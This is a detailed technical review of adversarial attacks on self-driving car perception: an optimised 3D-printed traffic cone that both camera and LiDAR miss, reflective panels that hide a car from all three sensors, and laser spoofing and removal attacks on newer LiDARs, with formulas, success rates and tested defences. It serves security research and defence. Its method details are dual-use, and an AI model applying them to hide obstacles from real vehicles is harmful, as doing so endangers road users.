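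- S is the mesh of the normal cone, and Sᵃ is the altered one.
- T is a set of changes in position and heading, and t is one change drawn from it at random.
- Lₐ, the adversarial loss, measures how confidently the detectors still report the object.
- Lᵣ, the realizability loss, penalises shapes that are hard to print or that sink into the road.
- λ sets how much Lᵣ counts compared with Lₐ.
- Δ measures how far the vertices have moved, and ε is the most they may move. In the main tests, ε was 2 cm along each axis.

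To compute Lₐ, the software first simulates what each sensor would record. It casts laser beams at the mesh and adds the points where they hit to a point cloud recorded on a real road. It also draws the mesh into the matching camera image. It uses a calibration matrix, which describes where the camera sits relative to the LiDAR, to place the cone in the same position in both.

Both renderers are differentiable, so the optimiser can calculate how moving each vertex changes the points and pixels. Apollo then sorts the LiDAR points into cells, where a point counts as 1 if it is inside a cell and 0 if it is outside. A small movement doesn't change this value unless the point crosses a border, so it gives the optimiser no indication of which way to move the vertex.

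Cao and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no value with a graded one:

inclusion = (1 − dₓ / L) × (1 − d_y / W) × (1 − d_z / H)

L, W and H are the cell's length, width and height. In the simplest version, dₓ, d_y and d_z are the distances from the point to the cell's centre along each axis. For a cell 1 m wide in every direction and centred on (1, 1, 0), a point at (0.8, 0.7, 0.1) has an inclusion value of 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.504, even though it is inside the cell. The remaining 0.496 goes to neighbouring cells that don't contain the point, so the features used in the search differ from those the real detector would receive.

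A steeper curve solves most of this problem. Along the first axis, it is:

dₓ = L/2 + L/2 × tanh(μ × (distance to centre − L/2))

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and μ controls how steeply. With μ = 100, the example point gets an inclusion value of 1.0. A point 1 cm inside one border of the cell, and well inside the others, gets 0.88, and a point 1 cm outside that border gets 0.12. Because the value changes gradually, the optimiser can still use its gradient near the border.

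The attack's success rate depends heavily on μ. In a test on 20 scenes, it was 75% with μ = 10, 100% with μ = 100 and 60% with μ = 1,000. A low value probably blurs the cell borders too much, while a high value leaves almost no slope.

The inclusion values are enough to calculate every feature the LiDAR detector needs. For example, summing them over all points gives the number of points in a cell, and weighting each point's height by its inclusion value gives the average height.

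The detectors then process the simulated data and output their confidence that an object is present. For learned fusion, Lₐ would be the confidence in the network's final output. Apollo and Autoware.AI merge detections by fixed rules that have no usable gradient, so MSF-ADV adds the LiDAR and camera detectors' confidences and minimises the sum.

Averaging over T makes the shape robust to changes in the cone's position and angle. A cone that goes undetected at exactly 7 m is of little use to an attacker if the car detects it at 20 m and stops. During the search, the software therefore moves the cone to random positions 5 to 35 m ahead of the car and up to 30 cm to either side, and turns it by up to 5 degrees.

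Printability comes from Lᵣ, which has two parts:

Lᵣ = sum over neighbouring vertices of ‖Δvᵢ − Δv_q‖² + β × (lowest point of Sᵃ − lowest point of S)²

Here Δvᵢ is the movement of one vertex, Δv_q is the movement of a neighbour, and β is a weight. If two neighbours both move 2 cm outwards, the difference between their movements is zero, so they add nothing to the loss. If one moves 2 cm outwards and the other 2 cm inwards, the difference is 4 cm and the pair adds 16 cm². The search therefore favours gentle bulges over spikes. The second part keeps the base of the cone at road level. The smoothness term reduced the share of mesh faces that cut through other faces from 89% to 14% without lowering the success rate.

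At each step, the optimiser moves the vertices slightly in the direction that lowers the total loss, then pulls back any vertex that has exceeded the limit of 2 cm along each axis. A vertex can therefore move at most 3.46 cm diagonally, and the cone's vertices moved 3.28 cm on average. Nearly every vertex must have ended up close to its limit, so the attack relies on small changes over the whole surface rather than one large dent.

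### Detector tests in 100 recorded scenes

Cao and colleagues combined two LiDAR detectors, from Apollo 2.5 and 5.5, with two camera detectors, Apollo 5.5's and YOLO v3, which Autoware.AI uses. They tested a 1 m traffic cone, a bench and a toy car large enough for a child to sit in. For each object, they selected 100 KITTI scenes in which the software always detected the normal version, and placed the object 7 m ahead, the braking distance at 25 mph. An attack counted as a success only if both the LiDAR detector and the camera detector missed the object.

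| LiDAR detector + camera detector | Traffic cone | Bench | Toy car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo 5.5 + Apollo 5.5 | 100% | Not tested | 91% |
| Apollo 2.5 + Apollo 5.5 | 100% | Not tested | 96% |
| Apollo 5.5 + YOLO v3 | Not tested | 100% | 93% |
| Apollo 2.5 + YOLO v3 | Not tested | 100% | 97% |

Ordinary damage would rarely have had this effect. When the researchers moved the cone's vertices at random by about the same average distance, both detectors missed it in only 8% of scenes. A genetic algorithm, which improves shapes by trial and error instead of using gradients, reached 9% after generating 2,000 shapes per scene.

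The attack also worked at distances other than 7 m. With the cone placed at random positions between 5 and 35 m ahead, both detectors missed it about 96% of the time. Without the averaging over T, the rate fell to about 80%.

The paper does not show how hard the camera detector was to fool, and it gives no separate detection rates for the two sensors. In their later tests of defences, Cao and colleagues counted a normal cone as detected if either detector reported it. If they selected the 100 scenes in the same way, the camera detector may already have missed the normal cone in some of them, so the attack would have needed to defeat only the LiDAR detector in those scenes. However, they say on their project page that both detectors generally found a normal cone in their miniature test, which suggests that the camera was of some use.

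MSF-ADV is a white-box attack. In *Demo*, a 2022 workshop abstract, Cao, Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows both detectors completely and can record sensor data on the target road beforehand. To see what happens when the attacker has the wrong model, the researchers tested toy cars optimised for one pair of detectors on the other pairs. The attack still succeeded about 75% of the time on average.

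This figure probably overstates how well the attack would work on an unknown car. The two LiDAR detectors and two camera detectors form four pairs, and each pair shares one detector with two of the other three. In most of these transfers, the object therefore had to fool only one unfamiliar detector. The researchers caution that two driving stacks may be too few to support a general conclusion. They informed 31 companies that develop or test automated cars. By May 18, 2021, 19 had replied, and most were still investigating whether the attack affected them, according to Cao and colleagues.

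### Printed objects on a road and in miniature

Rendered data cannot show whether the attack works with a printed object and real sensors. Early in the project, when Cao and colleagues had access to a car with a 64-beam LiDAR, they printed a full-size 75 cm object that looked like an odd rock, placed it on a quiet road and drove the car past it manually. The Apollo 2.5 LiDAR detector missed the object in 107 of 108 frames. The detector found an ordinary box of the same size in 84 of 99 frames, which makes this box a better baseline than the one in the 2019 test.

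The researchers then lost access to the car and report numbers from this test only for LiDAR. To test the camera and LiDAR together, they built a miniature road from printed sheets of paper and placed a 15 cm cone on it, representing a 1 m cone at a scale of 1:6.67. They recorded it with a phone camera and a 16-beam LiDAR, and scaled the LiDAR points up to full size before passing them to Apollo's detectors.

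| | Apollo 5.5 LiDAR + camera | Apollo 2.5 LiDAR + Apollo 5.5 camera |
|---|---|---|
| Normal cone detected | 19 of 20 positions | 16 of 20 positions |
| Altered cone missed by both detectors | 18 of 20 positions | 17 of 20 positions |

The researchers optimised the cone for the Apollo 5.5 pair. The second column shows how well it transfers to a pair with a different LiDAR detector but the same camera detector. With only 20 positions tested, the true success rate for the Apollo 5.5 pair could be as low as about 70%.

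The distance is a more serious limitation. All 20 positions correspond to 3 to 3.5 m from the sensors at full size, because the detectors found the normal cone most reliably there. A car that takes 0.3 seconds to react and brakes at 6 m/s² can stop within 3.5 m only at speeds below about 18 km/h. At ordinary speeds, the detectors would have to miss the cone from much farther away for the attack to cause a crash. The miniature test shows that a printed shape can fool a real camera and LiDAR, but it did not cover the longer distances at which a car would need to start braking.

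The researchers did not drive an automated car at a printed cone, citing cost and safety. Limited real-world testing is common in the field. In *SoK*, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on car perception and listed it among the main gaps. They also found that few of the studies attacked fusion.

### One hundred runs in Apollo

For the closed-loop test, Cao and colleagues imported the altered cone into LGSVL and placed it in the centre of a single-lane road. Apollo 5.0 drove a virtual car towards the cone at 30 km/h. They made 100 runs with the altered cone and 100 with a normal one, each lasting about 20 seconds.

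| | Runs | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Normal cone | 100 | 0% |
| Altered cone | 100 | 100% |

Apollo always stopped in time for the normal cone but drove into the altered one without slowing down. According to the logs, both the camera and LiDAR detectors missed the altered cone in every frame, so the failure occurred before the fusion step.

These logs make the test more informative about fusion than the later removal attack, for which the researchers did not report any camera detections. They also limit what can be learned from the crashes about Apollo's own fusion rules. Neither sensor's detector found the cone, so an "either" rule, a "both" rule and Apollo's weights would all have missed it. The assumption that the two detectors make independent errors failed because the optimiser searches for shapes that both miss.

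The 100 runs all tested the same situation. The road, the cone, its position, the target speed and the default camera and LiDAR settings stayed the same, and the car's path varied only slightly because of randomness in the simulation and delayed or lost sensor messages. If the researchers repeated this test many times, they could expect a collision rate of at least 97%. The rate on a curve, in the rain or at 60 km/h is unknown.

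The simulator result is also better for the attacker than the recorded scenes would suggest. A car travelling at 30 km/h takes a little over three seconds to get from 35 m to 8 m from the cone, which is roughly the last point at which it can stop. A LiDAR makes about 32 sweeps in that time. If the detectors missed the cone 96% of the time in each sweep, independently, the chance of missing it in all 32 would be about 27%. The real chance is higher because sweeps are not independent, and a cone missed in one will probably be missed in the next. The simulated road may also have made the attack easier, with simple scenery and clean sensor data. A test with many roads would show how often a cone stays hidden for the whole approach.

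### Whether the attacker needed to fool both sensors

Cao and colleagues did not test a cone optimised against only one sensor, which would have shown whether fusion protects Apollo while the other sensor still works. If Apollo had stopped for a cone that only the LiDAR missed, the camera would have prevented a crash, and an attacker would have needed to fool both sensors.

Apollo's recent default settings appear to stop camera-only tracks within 50 m from reaching the planner, and at 30 km/h the car needs only about 8 m to brake. If Apollo 5.0 worked in a similar way, a cone hidden from the LiDAR alone could have caused the same crashes. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that fusion cannot help when both detectors fail, but it doesn't show that both have to fail for the car to crash.

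The closest available comparison is a test of a different attack on learned fusion. In *AdvMTO*, Cui, Tan and colleagues (2026) changed both the colour and the shape of a digital cone and inserted it into scenes from nuScenes. They then gave each fusion network the altered cone in one sensor's data and the normal cone in the other's. An attack succeeded if the network's confidence in the cone fell below 0.3.

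| Data containing the altered cone | BEVFusion | DeepInteraction |
|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 44 of 180 | 181 of 181 |
| LiDAR only | 116 of 180 | 51 of 181 |
| Both | 148 of 180 | 181 of 181 |

DeepInteraction failed to detect the cone every time the camera image changed, even though its LiDAR data still showed a normal cone. BEVFusion depended more on LiDAR. Neither network reliably used the intact sensor to correct the other, so an attacker who knows which sensor a network relies on may not need to fool both.

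Cui and colleagues also tested their own version of MSF-ADV on learned fusion, which the 2021 study had left to future work. It succeeded in 72.5% of cases on DeepInteraction but only 3.0% on BEVFusion. MSF-ADV normally optimises an object for a particular scene, but this version required one shape that worked in every scene, which is harder to find. The low figure therefore does not prove that BEVFusion would resist the original attack.

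### Emergency braking, radar and additional sensors

Many cars have automatic emergency braking, a separate system that brakes when a collision seems imminent. It may use radar or ultrasonic sensors that the cone was not designed to fool, so it could stop the car even if Apollo missed the cone. Cao and colleagues reply that driving software should avoid obstacles itself and treat emergency braking only as a backup. They cite a finding that the emergency braking systems in popular car models fail 60% of the time, and they add that a vehicle behind might hit a car that stops suddenly.

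The first reply is right about where the fault lies but doesn't address whether the car would crash. The 60% figure comes from a news report about pedestrians, and a traffic cone is a different kind of target. Even taken at face value, the figure would mean that emergency braking prevented 40% of the crashes, a large improvement on a 100% collision rate. Braking late for a cone does risk being hit from behind, but it is still usually better than hitting something designed to cause damage. The researchers don't list a separate emergency-braking system among the modules in their Apollo runs, so its effect remains untested.

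Radar could also be part of the fusion. Cao and colleagues say they left it out because fusion research rarely used it. They found ten camera-LiDAR designs published at leading conferences between 2017 and 2019, and none included radar. They also argue that an object's shape affects radar echoes too, so an attacker could extend the search to a third sensor. The survey *Navigating Threats* (2024) describes objects built by later researchers that defeat all three sensors.

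Published research, however, is a poor guide to which sensors cars carry, and Apollo already accepted radar input. Radar might also detect more dangerous versions of the attack. An ordinary cone is soft and light, so the researchers suggest that an attacker could make it heavy or hide something harmful behind it. If the added weight were metal, the cone would probably return a stronger radar echo than a hollow plastic one.

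More cameras and LiDARs at different positions on the car might also help, because the attacker would have to find one shape that works from several angles. Cao and colleagues recommend this as a short-term measure but did not test it. The averaging over T already covers changes in angle of up to 5 degrees, and two sensors mounted 1.5 m apart would view a cone 20 m away from directions that differ by only about 4 degrees. The views would differ much more at close range, when the car has less room to stop.

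One objection is that an attacker could simply throw rocks or nails onto the road to cause a crash. Cao and colleagues answer that these also endanger human drivers, while their cone exploits a weakness specific to automated cars. People can see the cone and steer around it.

### Defences against the altered cone

Cao and colleagues tested six existing defences. Four alter the sensor data before it reaches the detectors, to try to erase the small shape changes. They reduce the precision of the numbers, smooth the data, compress the image as a JPEG, or pass it through a network trained to reproduce normal images. Smoothing, which replaces each value with the median of the values around it, worked best. It lowered the attack's success rate on the cone from 100% to 66% without reducing detection of the normal cone. When the researchers applied any of these methods too strongly, the success rate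 rose again because the detectors could no longer find even a normal cone.

The other two defences retrain the detector. Baidu had not released the training data for Apollo's models, so the researchers could retrain only YOLO v3, using the bench. Adding altered benches to the training data reduced the attack's success rate to 69%, while the detectors still found every normal bench. Adversarial training, which creates new attacks throughout training, reduced the rate only to 95%. The researchers suspect this was because they used only two optimisation steps per attack to save time, which may have produced weak examples.

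The researchers conclude that a 66% attack success rate is still too high. This is true for single frames, but a car receives many frames as it approaches. If smoothing gave the detectors an independent 34% chance of finding the cone in each frame, the chance of missing it in 15 consecutive frames would be about 0.2%. Successive frames are similar, so the real benefit would be smaller. The researchers did not repeat the Apollo runs with smoothing, so it is unclear how many of the 100 crashes it would have prevented.

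The researchers also tested cones designed without any knowledge of the defence. Earlier work had shown that attackers can bypass all four data-altering methods by including them when optimising the attack. MSF-ADV already simulates the sensors and the sorting of points into cells, and an attacker could add smoothing as one more step.

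## Small objects that hide a car from LiDAR, camera and radar, 2024

The printed cone of 2021 defeated a camera and a LiDAR, but many automated cars also carry radar. If a stack accepts an obstacle that any one of the three sensors detects, an attacker has to defeat all three to hide it. Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024) showed in *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving* that a single type of object can do this. Two small panels hid a car from all three sensors on a real test car in 90% of frames.

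### How one panel disturbs three sensors

A car's radar sends out a radio wave with a steadily rising frequency. By the time an echo returns, the radar is transmitting at a higher frequency, and the difference gives the distance:

frequency difference = rate of rise × 2 × distance / speed of light

An echo from an object 30 m away takes 200 nanoseconds to return. If the transmitted frequency rises by 30 MHz per microsecond, the difference between the transmitted and received frequencies is 6 MHz. The software looks for peaks among these differences, and the height of a peak depends on how much energy the object reflects back to the radar. Trees, buildings and lamp posts also return echoes, so the software ignores any peak below a threshold, which it sets from the background noise.

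An attacker can hide a car from radar without covering all of it. Smooth metal reflects radar waves much as a mirror reflects light. If a tilted reflective panel sends enough of the signal away from the receiver, the hidden car's echo falls below the detection threshold. Lowering the threshold would make the attack harder, but the car using the radar would brake for more false alarms.

Most earlier radar attacks transmitted false signals. According to Zhu and colleagues, these attacks needed either timing accurate to less than a nanosecond or a transmitter at a fixed angle and distance. *MadRadar* describes a more flexible method that estimates the victim radar's settings in real time and can add, remove or move detections. A reflective panel doesn't transmit anything, so it needs no timing. *TileMask* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2023) had already used reflection to hide a car from a neural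 radar detector, with a 93% success rate. The 2024 study targets the simpler threshold method, which the researchers say existing fusion systems use.

The panel also carries a colour pattern that misleads the camera detector. It affects the LiDAR mainly through its position. It adds a cluster of points near the car and can block some of the car's own points, so the LiDAR detector may fail to recognise the car.

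### Choosing positions, angles and colours together

More and larger panels would hide a car more reliably but would also be easier to notice. Zhu and colleagues therefore searched for the panels that minimise this sum:

LiDAR confidence + camera confidence + radar confidence + α × number of panels + β × total area

The weights α and β set how much the attacker cares about keeping the panels few and small. A threshold detector has no confidence score, so the researchers converted the height of the radar peak into one:

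radar confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(threshold − peak))

A peak exactly at the threshold gives 0.5, and one that lies 3 units below it gives about 0.05.

The researchers varied one property of a panel at a time in 100 KITTI scenes to find out which properties affect which sensor. For each property, they recorded the average gap between a detector's highest and lowest confidence, where 0 means the property made no difference.

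| | Position | Size | Angle | Colour pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiDAR | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.15 | No effect |
| Camera | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.12 | Large effect, known from earlier work |
| Radar | 0.93 | 0.29 | 0.65 | No effect |

The panels' position strongly affects all three sensors, and little else about the panels affects the LiDAR, so the researchers could choose positions first and leave the LiDAR out of most of the remaining search. The first step favours positions where the panels lower the LiDAR detector's confidence, cover pixels that matter to the camera detector, and block the parts of the car that reflect most radar energy. An optimiser then adjusts the panels' colours for the camera and their angles for the radar, and the software removes any piece of a panel that contributes little.

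The search covers many simulated distances between the two cars and adds random errors to the panels' positions and angles, so that the result does not depend on exact placement. The attack is white-box, and the attacker can also collect similar sensor data beforehand. The attacker chooses the road, the weather and the car to hide, and needs to succeed only once.

### Tests on a real car

The test vehicle was a Lincoln MKZ with a 32-beam LiDAR, a camera and a 77 GHz radar. PointPillars processed the LiDAR data, and YOLO v3 processed the images. Zhu and colleagues counted the other car, a Honda sedan, as detected if at least one of the three detectors found it, which extends the "either" rule to three sensors. This criterion is as demanding for the attacker as the one used for the printed cone. They did not run a particular fusion program in these tests.

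Two drones held the panels in place while the researchers approached the Honda by car, from 30 m to 5 m away, several times in each of two scenes. The panels had a total area of about a quarter of a square metre, roughly a tenth of the rear of a car.

| Share of frames in which the car was detected | No attack (343 frames) | Attack (351 frames) |
|---|---|---|
| LiDAR | 97% | 4% |
| Camera | 99% | 7% |
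| Radar | 100% | 0% |
| At least one sensor | Not reported | 10% |

A majority vote would have done worse than the "either" rule. The radar never detected the car, so a majority would have required both the LiDAR and the camera to detect it, which could have happened in at most 4% of frames.

Most of the surviving detections came too late to be of much use:

| Distance to the hidden car | Detected by at least one sensor |
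|---|---|
| 30 to 15 m | 0% |
| 15 to 10 m | 5% |
| 10 to 5 m | 24% |

These figures fit the overall 10% only if roughly 40% of the frames came from the last 5 m, perhaps because the car slowed there. The average therefore understates how well the attack worked at the distances where a car has to start braking. With a reaction delay of 0.3 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², a car needs about 9 m to stop from 20 mph and 19 m from 30 mph.

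The detection rate changed little across the test conditions. It was 7% to 11% at speeds of 5, 10, 15 and 20 mph. It was 12% when the test car approached the Honda from the rear left, 9% from the rear right or directly behind, and 11% when another vehicle passed by. It stayed around 10% when the panels were 15 cm out of position and turned by 12 degrees, more than the drones' average error.

Zhu and colleagues report no test at night, in rain or under different lighting. Lighting should affect the camera part of the attack most, because it changes how the colours appear in the image. Radar does not depend on light, and it missed the car in every frame. The researchers also did not test above 20 mph or from farther than 30 m, so it is unclear whether a car on a fast road would detect the other vehicle before the panels took effect.

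The researchers also tried fixing the panels to the car they wanted to hide, instead of hovering them over the road with drones. They disguised one panel as an advertisement and the other as part of a roof sign. The LiDAR detected the car in 6% of 138 frames, the camera in 1% and the radar in none. This version is more worrying in practice than the drones because the panels stay in position without any control and look like things people attach to cars.

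### What Apollo's planner did

The road tests measured missed detections rather than crashes, so Zhu and colleagues gave the perception results from the two scenes to Apollo's planning module to estimate the effect on driving. The simulated car stopped 8 m before the Honda without the attack, but hit it in both scenes with the attack.

Apollo did not run as a full stack in this test, because the detections came from the researchers' own set of detectors. Two scenes are also too few to estimate a collision rate. The researchers do not say whether the test was closed-loop.

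Zhu and colleagues' explanation for the crashes depends partly on tracking. A car at 20 mph goes from 10 m to 5 m away in a little over half a second, or five or six LiDAR sweeps. At a detection rate of 24%, the software would detect the obstacle about once in those sweeps. Trackers usually require several detections before they accept a new object, so the obstacle might never reach the planner. This explanation is plausible, but they give no separate results for the tracker.

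### One, two or three sensors under attack

Zhu and colleagues also compared their panels with a rooftop object that Tu and colleagues had designed to hide a car from camera-LiDAR fusion. The comparison used 100 KITTI scenes. Zhu's team simulated the radar signals because KITTI has no radar data.

| Attack | LiDAR detects the car | Camera detects it | Radar detects it | At least one detects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
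| Roof object, designed against camera and LiDAR | 51% | 1% | 100% | 100% |
| Panels in random positions | 93% | 45% | 88% | 99% |
| Panels from the full search | 2% | 3% | 1% | 6% |

The roof object kept the camera from detecting the car in nearly all scenes and halved the LiDAR's detection rate. Under the "either" rule, the stack still detected the car every time because the radar did. Under a majority vote, the camera or LiDAR would also have had to detect the car, and the stack would have detected it in only 51% or 52% of scenes. An attack that fully defeated both the camera and the LiDAR would reduce this to zero.

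As with two sensors, the "either" rule also accepts phantom objects. With radar added, these include the radar's ordinary false echoes and any objects that an attack like MadRadar adds. The 100% in the table covers only detections of the real car, not how often a stack using this rule would stop for an object that isn't there.

The panels were almost useless when placed at random, even though the researchers still optimised their other properties. Hanging reflective, colourful boards near a car would therefore probably achieve very little without access to the victim's models.

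### Whether fusion software makes use of the radar

A third sensor protects the car only if the fusion software gives it enough influence. Zhu and colleagues estimated each sensor's influence in seven fusion designs by changing the panels' positions, angles and colours separately. They used the effect of position to measure the LiDAR's influence, angle for the radar's and colour for the camera's.

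| Fusion design | LiDAR | Camera | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted Box Fusion (object-level) | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| HD-FPNet (cascaded) | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| BEVFusion (learned, no radar) | 0.81 | 0.19 | – |
| Radarnet (learned, no camera) | 0.90 | – | 0.10 |
| CRFNet (learned, no LiDAR) | – | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| LFusion (learned, no LiDAR) | – | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| RRPN (cascaded, no LiDAR) | – | 0.01 | 0.99 |

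HD-FPNet receives data from all three sensors but depends mostly on the camera, so its radar would be a weak safeguard. Weighted Box Fusion relies on the sensors almost equally. The researchers conclude that it is more robust than the other designs because an attack on only some of the sensors may not change its result.

These shares are rough. The researchers' measurements show that a panel's position affects the camera and the radar as much as the LiDAR, so crediting its whole effect to the LiDAR probably overstates that sensor's importance. For BEVFusion, the direction is credible even if the 0.81 is not exact, because it agrees with Cui and colleagues' cleaner test of one sensor at a time.

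Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, examined radar's value more directly. They tested five camera-radar models on recorded nuScenes data, corrupting either the images or the radar points but never both. Two of the models, RADIANT and CRN, detect objects. The table shows how much their average precision, a standard measure of detection quality, changed at the strongest setting of each attack.

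| Attack | RADIANT | CRN |
|---|---|---|
| Camera: vertical motion blur | −25% | −25% |
| Radar: 70% of points removed | −3% | −3% |
| Radar: distances wrong by 200% | −4% | −8% |
| Radar: 50% extra false points | −2% | −7% |

Zhou and colleagues attribute the small losses under radar attack to the models' dependence on the camera. The detectors usually find candidate objects in the image and keep only the radar points that match one. This limits the harm from false radar points, but it also means that correct radar points can't restore an object the camera has missed.

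The 25% loss may understate the problem. The researchers blurred only the front camera, but nuScenes cars have six. If the scores cover all six views, the five intact cameras kept the average up. Both models' scores also levelled off at almost the same value under very different kinds of blur, as one would expect if the front view had stopped contributing anything.

Camera attacks also degraded the other three models, which estimate depth, far more than radar attacks did. The strongest vertical blur increased the average error of one of them, Cam&mmWave, about fivefold, although its radar data was intact. Removing 70% of the radar points increased the error by only 3%.

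Zhou and colleagues did not test driving. Unlike the panels, none of their radar attacks removed every echo from one particular car. Their results apply to five models that use radar as a supplement. A stack with an independent radar detector, like the one on the Lincoln, could still benefit from radar when the camera fails.

### Defences

Zhu and colleagues tried retraining the detectors to make them less sensitive to objects in the positions the attack exploits. They collected such positions around 6,851 vehicles from KITTI and penalised the model during training when an object placed there changed its output. Under attack, the retrained system detected half of the cars, up from 6% before retraining. It detected every car when there was no attack.

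The test appears to have used separate KITTI scenes, so the 50% could mean that half the cars stayed hidden throughout. If a car were instead detected in half the frames of a single approach, that might be enough for a tracker. The researchers consider the remaining success rate high.

Zhou and colleagues propose that fusion software should continually estimate how reliable each sensor is, compare the sensors' measurements, and give less weight to one that seems wrong. If the camera failed badly, the stack could switch to relying mainly on radar. They have not built or tested this design. It would address their own attacks, which always leave one sensor intact. But the panels make all three detectors miss the car, so comparing their detections would show no disagreement.

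They also suggest predicting the current scene from earlier frames. This could help if a car the software was already tracking suddenly vanished, but it would not help with a parked car the panels had hidden from the start.

The University at Buffalo researchers who led the 2024 study say their controlled experiments do not show that existing automated vehicles are unsafe, according to Kaiser (2024) in *UB researchers find vulnerabilities in safety of AI in driverless cars*. Their radar attacks assume full knowledge of a car's radar detection, which they think members of the public are unlikely to obtain. Yi Zhu, the lead author, told Kaiser that there was still "a long way to go in creating an infallible defense".

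## Laser attacks on newer LiDARs and moving vehicles, 2024-2025

The simulated laser attacks on Apollo and on fusion models assumed that a laser affects a LiDAR on a moving car the same way it affects one on a bench. Most of the bench measurements came from a single sensor, the Velodyne VLP-16. Two studies from the University of California, Irvine and Keio University, presented in 2024 and 2025, tested laser attacks on a wider range of LiDARs and then on a road. They found that a laser can hide obstacles from most of the newer LiDARs tested, even at 60 km/h, but that precise phantoms are much harder to create than earlier work had assumed.

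### Nine LiDARs instead of one

Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, examined nine LiDARs introduced between 2016 and 2021. Three were older Velodyne models, including the VLP-16, and six were newer sensors from Leddar, Ouster, Intel, Livox, Hesai and RoboSense. Most of the newer sensors vary the timing or pattern of their laser pulses so that LiDARs on neighbouring cars don't interfere with each other. Earlier researchers had suggested both varying the timing and varying the pattern as defences against spoofing, but nobody had tested them.

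The researchers first attacked the VLP-16 with better optics and more precise timing. They injected more than 6,000 points across more than 80 degrees, whereas Cao and colleagues could reliably create only 60 in 2019. Outdoors in daylight, they still injected more than 6,500 points at 10 m. In the 2023 removal study, the laser affected fewer than 1,000 points at that distance, and Cao and colleagues found it weaker by day than by night. Sato and colleagues suspect that the earlier beam spread out too much, because sunlight is far too weak to explain the drop.

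The new laser was also fairly accurate. Individual points missed their intended distance by about 10 cm, and the whole pattern shifted by about 35 cm between sweeps. More than 6,000 points are enough to reproduce the whole visible surface of a nearby car, so the attack no longer depends on a detector that mistakes a sparse set of points for a car. The 2020 defences CARLO and SVF would probably fail against such a complete fake, though Sato and colleagues did not test either.

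Attackers could control the injected points this precisely only on the VLP-16. Even the slightly newer VLP-32c was harder to control because it fires two beams at once. The attacker's pulse reaches both receivers, so the injected points appeared in pairs at the same distance.

### How random timing and coded pulses limit phantoms

Timing randomisation fires each laser pulse slightly early or late, so the attacker cannot predict exactly when a fake echo should arrive. Each nanosecond of error moves the fake point by 15 cm.

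This effect varies greatly between sensors. The interval between firings had a standard deviation of 5 nanoseconds on the RoboSense Helios, while on the Livox Horizon it varied evenly over a range of 300 nanoseconds. These correspond to distance errors with a standard deviation of 0.75 m on the Helios and a maximum of 22.5 m on the Horizon. Sato and colleagues list 1.5 m and 45 m, twice as much, apparently because they did not halve the light's round trip. Their simulations used these larger errors, so they may overstate the protection. However, the simulations also treated each firing separately. If the random delays add up, an attacker who has to predict many firings ahead would make larger errors than they assumed.

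The Hesai XT32 appears to use pulse fingerprinting, sending two pulses for each measurement and varying the gap between them. It accepts an echo only if the gap matches, so an ordinary false pulse has no effect. The researchers still injected 113 points because some random pulses happened to have the right gap.

They then simulated the effect on detectors by placing a fake car 0 to 14 m ahead in a KITTI scene. The table shows how often PointPillars detected the fake car after training on different data.

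| Training data | No random timing | Random timing of the Helios | Random timing of the Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 100% | 2% | 39% |
| Waymo | 100% | 26% | 7% |
| Apollo | 88% | 48% | 0% |
| Lyft | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| nuScenes | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Random timing protects some detectors very well and others hardly at all. The models trained on Lyft and nuScenes data can detect a car from as few as 10 points, so they detect even a phantom car whose points are badly scattered. The same sensitivity made them harder to fool with removal attacks than the Waymo and Apollo models.

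Fingerprinting as strong as the XT32's reduced the success of injection by only 3% on average. The researchers simulated it by keeping 100 randomly chosen points of the fake car. This probably favors the attacker, because the XT32 accepted only about 2% of false points, which would leave around 40 of the 2,000 points in a nearby car. But the protection became significant only when they kept as few as 10 points, so keeping 40 would probably not have changed the result much.

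### Removing points without knowing the LiDAR's timing

The 2023 removal attack also depended on predictable timing, so it doesn't work on the newer sensors. Sato and colleagues replaced it with high-frequency removal, in which the laser fires pulses more often than the LiDAR does, so at least one false pulse arrives whenever the LiDAR can detect an echo. If this pulse is stronger than the real echo, the LiDAR records the false distance instead.

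The attacker can't choose that distance. It falls anywhere between zero and a maximum set by the time between attack pulses:

maximum false distance = speed of light × time between attack pulses / 2

If the attacker's laser fired every half a microsecond, a pedestrian's points would scatter along their beams between 0 and 75 m. The LiDAR or its software discards some of these points as too close, and the rest look like random noise, so no person-shaped cluster remains.

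| LiDAR | Protective feature | Points injected | Points removed by high-frequency removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLP-16 | None | 6,523 | 5,358 |
| VLP-32c | Two beams at once | 9,711 | 8,778 |
| Helios | Random timing | 3,203 | 4,108 |
| Horizon | Random timing | 19,182 | About 19,200 |
| Intel L515 | Random timing | 321 | About 206,000 |
| Ouster OS1-32 | Random timing | 28 | 28 |
| XT32 | Fingerprinting | 113 | 113 |

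The sensors record different numbers of points, so these totals can't be used to rank them by vulnerability. On the five newer models, the injected points also landed at random distances. The Ouster result shows little about random timing, because the researchers could not buy a strong enough laser at this LiDAR's unusual wavelength. The wavelength would no longer protect the sensor if suitable lasers became common.

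The Leddar Pixell, one of the newer sensors, was also vulnerable to the oldest attack, a 2015 method that replays a LiDAR's own pulses after a delay. The Pixell lights up a wide area with each flash instead of scanning it with a narrow beam. A single replayed pulse moved a whole row of its points far into the distance, which would hide any obstacle in that row.

In an outdoor test of high-frequency removal, Apollo's PointPillars model detected none of five real cars for 100 consecutive frames, a little over 10 seconds.

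### Collision rates in simulated Apollo runs

Sato and colleagues also ran Apollo 7.0 in closed-loop LGSVL tests, using the removal rates they had measured on each LiDAR. Apollo drove at 40 km/h towards a stationary sedan. The researchers varied the distance at which the attack began and ran each setting 10 times. These tests provide collision rates, which the 2023 removal study lacked.

| LiDAR and attack | Collisions, attack from 10 m | From 15 m | From 16 m | From 17 m | From 18, 19 or 20 m |
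|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLP-16, removal attack of 2023 | 0/10 | 5/10 | 8/10 | 9/10 | 10/10 each |
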